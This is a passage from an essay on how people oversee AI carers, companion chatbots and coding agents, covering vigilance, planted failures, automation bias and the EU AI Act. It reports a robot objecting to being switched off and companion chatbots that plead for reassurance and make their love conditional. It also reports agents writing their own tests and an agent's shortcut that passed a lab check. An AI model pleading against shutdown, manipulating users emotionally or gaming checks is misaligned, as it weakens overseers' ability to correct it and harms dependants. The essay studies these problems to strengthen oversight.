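Perhaps people can capture a caretaking role too, and some wealthy families have left childcare to nannies for generations. But a nanny can notice a need that nobody told her to look for, and she is accountable for what she does, so the baby still has a responsible carer watching him. The robots that Sharkey and Sharkey worried about could not notice such needs or be held accountable. As AI systems get better at noticing needs, the difference between them and a nanny will increasingly be who is accountable for a failure.

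A hospital unit where staff reset alerts without visiting the patient, as they did in Morgan-Rose Hart's case, is dangerous but probably not captured. Staff learn of the problem from the alert at once and could walk to the room in a minute. They also have a standard of their own, the observation schedule, even if they don't meet it. Neglect or alarm fatigue describes this better. A ward would come closer to capture if its staff had only ever observed patients by camera and believed that a normal pulse on the screen meant a patient was well.

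A developer who leaves a coding agent on auto-approval is looking after a program rather than a person. She may miss a bad change, but the program will often break and expose it, and she can usually restore yesterday's version. Bad changes are harder to catch if the agent also writes the tests, because a passing test then shows only that the code meets the agent's own standard. If no human has read the code for a year and customers' records turn out to be wrong, she may meet all four conditions.

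### An AI carer that outperforms every human

The most serious objection to worrying about capture is that capture may harm nobody. Suppose an AI system looks after frail older people better than any human could, noticing illness sooner, never losing patience and making fewer mistakes. Oversight is valuable only because it protects the dependant, and a less capable overseer may harm them instead. Preventing capture would then mean giving people worse care so that their relatives could feel in charge.

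Suppose the system makes one seriously wrong decision in 10,000, and a daughter who reviews them all would catch it half the time. She also overrules 1% of the good decisions, or about 100, and one in 20 of those mistakes does serious harm. On average, she causes five disasters, ten times as many as she prevents, so her father would be much safer if she left the system alone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same point about society in general. If AI systems are well aligned and more competent than humans, it could be a grave mistake for people to keep control, and human decisions might come to look like a ten-year-old's.

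But the daughter would have to know that the system was this good, and she can't learn that from her own experience. If she trusts it because of evidence from outside the company, such as hospital admissions, death rates and what residents say about their care, her standard of good care doesn't come from the provider, so she isn't captured in the full sense. Her neighbour, who trusts the same system because its own app rates it highly, may be captured and just lucky that the system is good.

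A system that is better on average can still stop working, for example because the company goes bankrupt. If there is a 1% chance of this each year, and it would do $100,000 of harm to a man with no backup, a reliable backup is worth up to $1,000 a year to him. The backup doesn't have to be his daughter. A local nursing service might do it better, if it doesn't rely on the same system.

The man may also care who looks after him. Some people would rather have a machine wash them than a stranger, or than their own daughter. Others want to be with someone who could have been elsewhere and chose to come. A system can't outperform a human at that, because these people value the visitor's choice. A father who never learns to comfort his child has also lost something, even if an AI system comforts her better.

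These answers don't show that capture is always harmful. If independent evidence is strong, a backup exists and the man is happy with the arrangement, his daughter has little reason to keep practising a job the system does better. In other cases, a captured role may resemble weak regulatory capture, with the dependant better off than he would be without the system but worse off than if someone could step in when it failed. Families who can't tell which of these situations they are in should worry most.

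### When the user looks after the AI system

In the cases so far, the carer loses her role by doing too little. She might also lose it by starting to look after the AI system and becoming reluctant to correct it or switch it off.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people interacted with a robot and then had the choice of switching it off. The robot behaved either socially, like a person, or functionally, like a machine. With some participants, it objected to being switched off, and those participants were more inclined to leave it on.

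The objection had an effect even when the robot hadn't been friendly. To the researchers' surprise, people hesitated longest when the robot that objected had behaved like a machine, perhaps because they needed time to make sense of a protest they hadn't expected. But people liked the machinelike robot less, which made the decision less stressful.

Participants lose nothing by leaving a robot on in a laboratory, and some may have done so out of politeness or curiosity. A mother would probably be less willing to leave a robot on if it had just frightened her son.

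Companion chatbots have much longer to influence people. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companions said they needed their users and made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it. Participants said that such pleas worked and that they felt obliged to look after the companion.

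Teenagers can feel this too. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), one user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, "even though I knew it was not real". Another valued a chatbot because it never asked for anything in return. A parent who has heard only accounts like the second may not think to ask whether their child feels responsible for a chatbot's happiness.

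These accounts don't tell us how common the feeling is. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a questionnaire that could help measure this. It includes items about feeling guilty after not talking to the AI for a while and about trying to calm it when it shows negative feelings. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200, but attachment includes romance and friendship as well as a sense of duty.

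None of this research tests whether protectiveness weakens oversight. Protectiveness could make people better at noticing faults but less willing to report them. People pay attention to what they care about, so a devoted user might be the first to notice that a chatbot has changed after an update, but she may also make excuses for it. In signal detection terms, both her sensitivity and her criterion for reporting a fault could rise.

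To test whether a robot's pleading delays people in noticing its mistakes or in switching it off, researchers could have a robot help a participant look after someone, played by an actor, and then make a mistake that seemed to put that person at risk. The robot would plead to stay on with half the participants and say nothing with the rest. The researchers would record how soon people noticed the mistake and, separately, how long they took to switch the robot off. If the pleading delayed only the switching off, reminding carers to pay attention wouldn't help, and it would make more sense to stop companies from building systems that plead.

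Some reluctance to switch off an AI system would be justified if the system really had interests. A father might then owe something to the chatbot as well as to his son, but he would still have to be willing to switch it off if it was harming the boy.

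## What keeps a human overseer effective

A father who is willing to switch off a chatbot still has to notice when he should. If his attention has flagged, he needs a rest. If he trusts the chatbot too much, he needs to see it fail, and if he has forgotten how to manage without it, he needs practice. Researchers have measured how well some of these remedies work, mostly in laboratory studies lasting no more than a few hours.

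### Shorter watches and second watchers

Breaks and rotation address the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break completely restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, but the right length for a watch is much less clear. Sharpe and colleagues say that safety-critical industries have no agreed limit on continuous monitoring, and they call for trials that compare rotation with attempts to strengthen people's attention.

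The drawback of rotation is that whoever takes over has to find out what has been happening. A lifeguard can hand over a pool in a minute, but a nurse needs longer to learn the recent history of twelve patients.

A second watcher may also help less than expected. Sharpe and colleagues warn that each member of a team may assume that a colleague, or the AI system, will catch a failure. Suppose two people would each independently notice 60% of failures. Together they would notice 84%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and notices only 35%, together they would notice 58%, slightly less than one person working alone.

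### Planted failures

Some airport X-ray machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into the picture of an ordinary bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. This makes weapons seem less rare and gives her feedback she almost never gets from real bags.

Signal detection theory shows why this could work. For someone who just wants to be right as often as possible, the best criterion is

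c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where p is the share of items that are faulty. This is why the reader in the earlier example, who met one failure in 1,000 replies, would catch fewer than 1% of them. If someone plants enough failures to make one reply in ten faulty, her best criterion falls from about 3.5 to about 1.1. She would then catch about 46% of the failures and query about 2% of the good replies. She would also have about 11% more to read.

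Planted failures also make attention easier to reward. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* mentions a paper which suggests that supervising AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. One reason may be that reviewers rarely find a failure they can be rewarded for. Suppose a check takes $3 worth of effort and catches 80% of failures, and one item in 10,000 is faulty. The bonus for each failure caught would have to be $37,500 to make checking worthwhile, and a reviewer who checked 50 items a day would earn it about once in 250 working days. If one item in every 100 were a planted failure, a bonus of about $375 would be enough, and the reviewer would earn it every two or three days.

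These calculations assume that she can't tell planted failures from real ones. If they look different, she may learn to spot only the planted ones. Planted failures should be judged by how many more real failures people catch, but airports can't easily measure this because nobody knows how many real weapons screeners miss. Most laboratory attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have had little success.

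Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in AI agents' work and giving overseers a break or more training when they miss them. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to grade staff. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends sharing anonymized results with the whole team.

Test alarms are harder to use in patient care, because a nurse who answers one leaves a real patient waiting. If she answers too many, she may also start to treat real alarms as tests.

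### Doing the task by hand

People can also take the task back from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this over three 30-minute sessions with the same three tasks as the earlier cockpit experiment.

In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, all three groups of participants caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group watched for faults themselves for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been doing badly did this, and a third group kept the automation throughout. After the manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures.

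Ten minutes is a short time to spend for that benefit. But the comparison group had no interruption, so a change of routine might have worked as well, as Mackworth's telephone message did. The experiment also ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a week.

Working unaided might preserve skill over longer periods, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI for this reason. The colonoscopy studies offer little support for this idea. The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without the software, and they found fewer adenomas in those than before. If the software caused the drop, the unaided work didn't prevent it.

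Practice may need feedback to be useful. A doctor rarely finds out which growths she missed, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw which defects they had missed and then fixed a much larger share of the next defects.

### Training people on failures

Most organisations only warn people that a system can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared such a warning with experience of real failures. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

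The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters made sure these students knew about both failures.

The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly but failed to report the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%), apparently because the warned students had learned from the first failure.

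Each group had only about a dozen students, but the first difference is too large to easily attribute to chance. But the lesson was narrow. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked up everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and a colleague had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more alert to missing alarms. A nurse who has seen a bed sensor fail may therefore look in on her patients more often but still accept a wrong dose from the same company's software.

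People who practise with a reliable system learn mainly that it is reliable, which helps to explain why *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is pessimistic about preventing complacency through practice alone.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

To reduce automation bias, an interface can make people record their own judgement before it shows them the system's. The system's answer then can't influence theirs, and any disagreement is on record.

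Suppose a nurse and an AI system each judge whether a patient needs a doctor. The nurse is right 90% of the time, the system 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 14% of patients. If a senior colleague settles those cases correctly, the only mistakes left are the 0.5% of cases in which both are wrong. If the nurse sees the system's answer first and always accepts it, 5% of the decisions are wrong.

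She needs the colleague, or some other way to settle disagreements, because the system is right in about two-thirds of them. If she always followed her own judgement, she would do worse than the system alone.

She has to assess every patient as if the system didn't exist, and her colleague has to review one in seven. Checking like this can easily use up whatever time an AI system saves. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of loan documents that an agent prepares in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying.

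Users may also dislike having to decide before they see the system's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that don't try to reduce their overreliance. Nearly all the physicians whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed did want to decide first, but they were discussing a prototype and had no patients waiting. A hospital could limit the drawbacks by hiding the system's answer in a random tenth of cases. It would still learn how often staff and system disagree, but it would protect the nurse's judgement only in that tenth.

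### Remedies for overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the overseer, and they propose more than 20 remedies in six groups. They do not test these remedies, but experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues are relevant to a few.

| Group | Examples | Results with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording your own view first, confirming risky steps | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked for permission |
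| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, reviewing work in batches, automatic checks | Anthropic's software blocked 89% of the same commands |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, tracking how long reviews take, audits | Researchers have used planted errors to measure oversight, but not as a lasting remedy |
| Training and exercises | Unaided practice, learning which errors to expect | Programmers fixed 28% of silent defects before feedback and 51% after it, with no comparison group |
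| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Proposal only |
| Role design | Choosing qualified overseers, rewarding careful review | Proposal only |

The permission prompts did badly, even though they are the most familiar safeguard in the table. Asking an overseer to confirm a step helps only if she reads what she is confirming.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors can still work after an overseer's judgement has weakened, even if she hasn't noticed. This is an advantage because the programmers who missed defects were nearly as confident as those who fixed them. Tracking how quickly people approve an agent's work, or how seldom they disagree with it, is less informative, because either could change when people become careless or when the agent improves. Planted errors of constant difficulty could help to distinguish these causes.

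#### Fieldwork in a laboratory

An overseer also needs suitable tools. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, divide effective oversight into four components:

- knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails
- observation of what it is doing
- control over what it may do
- intervention in time to prevent harm

They argue that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation someone needs to judge when to press it.

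The evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the laboratory's test, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

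Reading everything an agent does is impractical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend showing people a few signs that would reveal an important failure in time to act.

The laboratory's lead researcher used such a sign for a task about how flies walk. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move forward alternately. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the agent's analysis begins. The plot can't catch every error, because it still looks plausible if the agent attaches every label to the wrong video frame.

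The fieldwork shows well how a failure can escape notice, but Passi and Singh didn't measure whether people catch more failures when they have all four components. The laboratory's researchers also knew the right answers, which a carer usually doesn't.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has turned similar ideas into law. Its AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers, as appropriate, to:

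- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as a hospital that uses an AI system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

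These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in education or criminal justice. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so employers now only have to take measures to support their learning.

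Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to have competence and training, so Hallsworth is unfair to say that the Act does nothing to ensure they have the skill to do the job. He is largely right that it does nothing to ensure their attention or motivation. Article 26 also requires "necessary support", which a court might decide includes enough time and regular breaks, but the text doesn't mention either.

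Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a mismatch of responsibilities. The provider has to make overseers aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls conditions such as workload. They fear that providers will treat issuing a notice as enough to meet this duty. Bahner and colleagues' experiment suggests that a notice might achieve little.

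Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers could comply by encouraging people to doubt the system, and that people might then override good advice. They want technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and to hold both providers and deployers to account.

Oversight requirements will also be difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. Laux and Ruschemeier add that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the right decision was. Planted failures would avoid this problem, because whoever planted them knows the right decision.

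The Act will do little for families directly. Its definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and a general chatbot on a parent's phone probably isn't a high-risk system. Under the 2026 amendments, the provider's stated purpose largely determines whether part of a product counts as a safety component. A company that sells a talking speaker for companionship may therefore avoid the requirements, even if a family relies on the speaker to check whether an old man got up that morning.

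### Support the watcher or rely on her less?

Training, breaks and planted failures are ways to make people better at watching. Sharpe and colleagues would rather design work around the limits of attention, and Passi and Singh also want systems that people can oversee without watching continuously.

Anthropic's figures give this view some support. If the software and the testers failed independently, using both would stop 90.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for the software alone. Improving the software looks more worthwhile, since halving the share it misses would raise the combined figure to about 95%, while doubling the share that testers refuse would raise it to only about 92%.

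But those figures apply only to dangers that someone thought to test for. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. An automatic safeguard may miss a failure that its designers didn't foresee, and in that case even a poor human watcher is better than none. Each new safeguard also needs somebody to check that it still works, as Bainbridge said of alarms.

Asking people to watch harder can also backfire. Hallsworth distinguishes people who have too much to check and become exhausted from people who have too little to do and stop paying attention. These problems need almost opposite remedies, and one person can have both on the same day. He cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who had to do a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue.

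Designers can also help overseers by giving them more time to catch mistakes. Suppose a daughter visits her father every four days, and an AI system that manages his medication starts to get the doses wrong. If the mistake becomes dangerous after one day, she has a one in four chance of visiting in time. If the system can change a dose only in small daily steps, so that the danger takes four days to develop, she will always visit in time. She still has to recognise the problem, but she doesn't have to check more often.

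Hardly anyone in this debate defends constant monitoring, and the evidence is against it. It is harder to agree on how much designers can foresee. Designers can limit a medication dose, but no safeguard will detect that a man has stopped talking about his garden unless someone thought to measure that. Care depends on many such details, so however good the safeguards are, it also needs people who visit him, know him well and have time to notice changes.

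### What could work at home

Parents have no employer to plant failures, schedule breaks or find someone to cover a shift. The experiments tested these remedies in laboratories and workplaces, so applying them at home involves some guesswork.

The simplest remedy is probably a time limit. If the chatbot stops after 20 minutes, the child will come to find the parent or the room will go quiet, and either will bring the parent back. This restores the cue that parents lose when a chatbot keeps talking, so they don't have to remember to check. In the Reddit parent's two hours, the chatbot would have stopped about six times. A time limit doesn't help if the parent restarts the chat without asking what the child and the chatbot talked about.

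A parent can also see failures for herself before they cause harm. She could spend ten minutes asking the chatbot what her son might ask, such as whether he can eat the red berries in the garden. She would learn more from a bad answer than from any warning on the box, but little from a good one. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest that she should test each function separately, since sensible answers about berries don't show that the chatbot handles a frightened child well.

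The daughter who checks her father's medicines could write out the list from his prescriptions once a month, before she looks at the system's version. This gives her both practice and an independent judgement. If it takes 20 minutes each time, that is four hours a year. She would miss most one-off mistakes, but she would find a lasting one within about a month and would still know how to do the job. Between visits, she could see through the clear lid of a pill box whether Tuesday's pills are gone, though not whether he swallowed them.

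Two parents can take turns overseeing a chatbot, as long as they agree whose turn it is. A visitor may help a single parent, who can't take turns. Coney recommends that banks use outside reviewers because those reviewers haven't grown used to the system. In the same way, a grandmother hearing the chatbot for the first time may notice something a parent no longer does.

Companies could plant errors in the summaries they send to families who agree to it. A weekly summary might occasionally describe a conversation about whales that never took place, and the parent would press a button when she spotted it. A false alert about a child's distress would be cruel and would teach parents to doubt real alerts.
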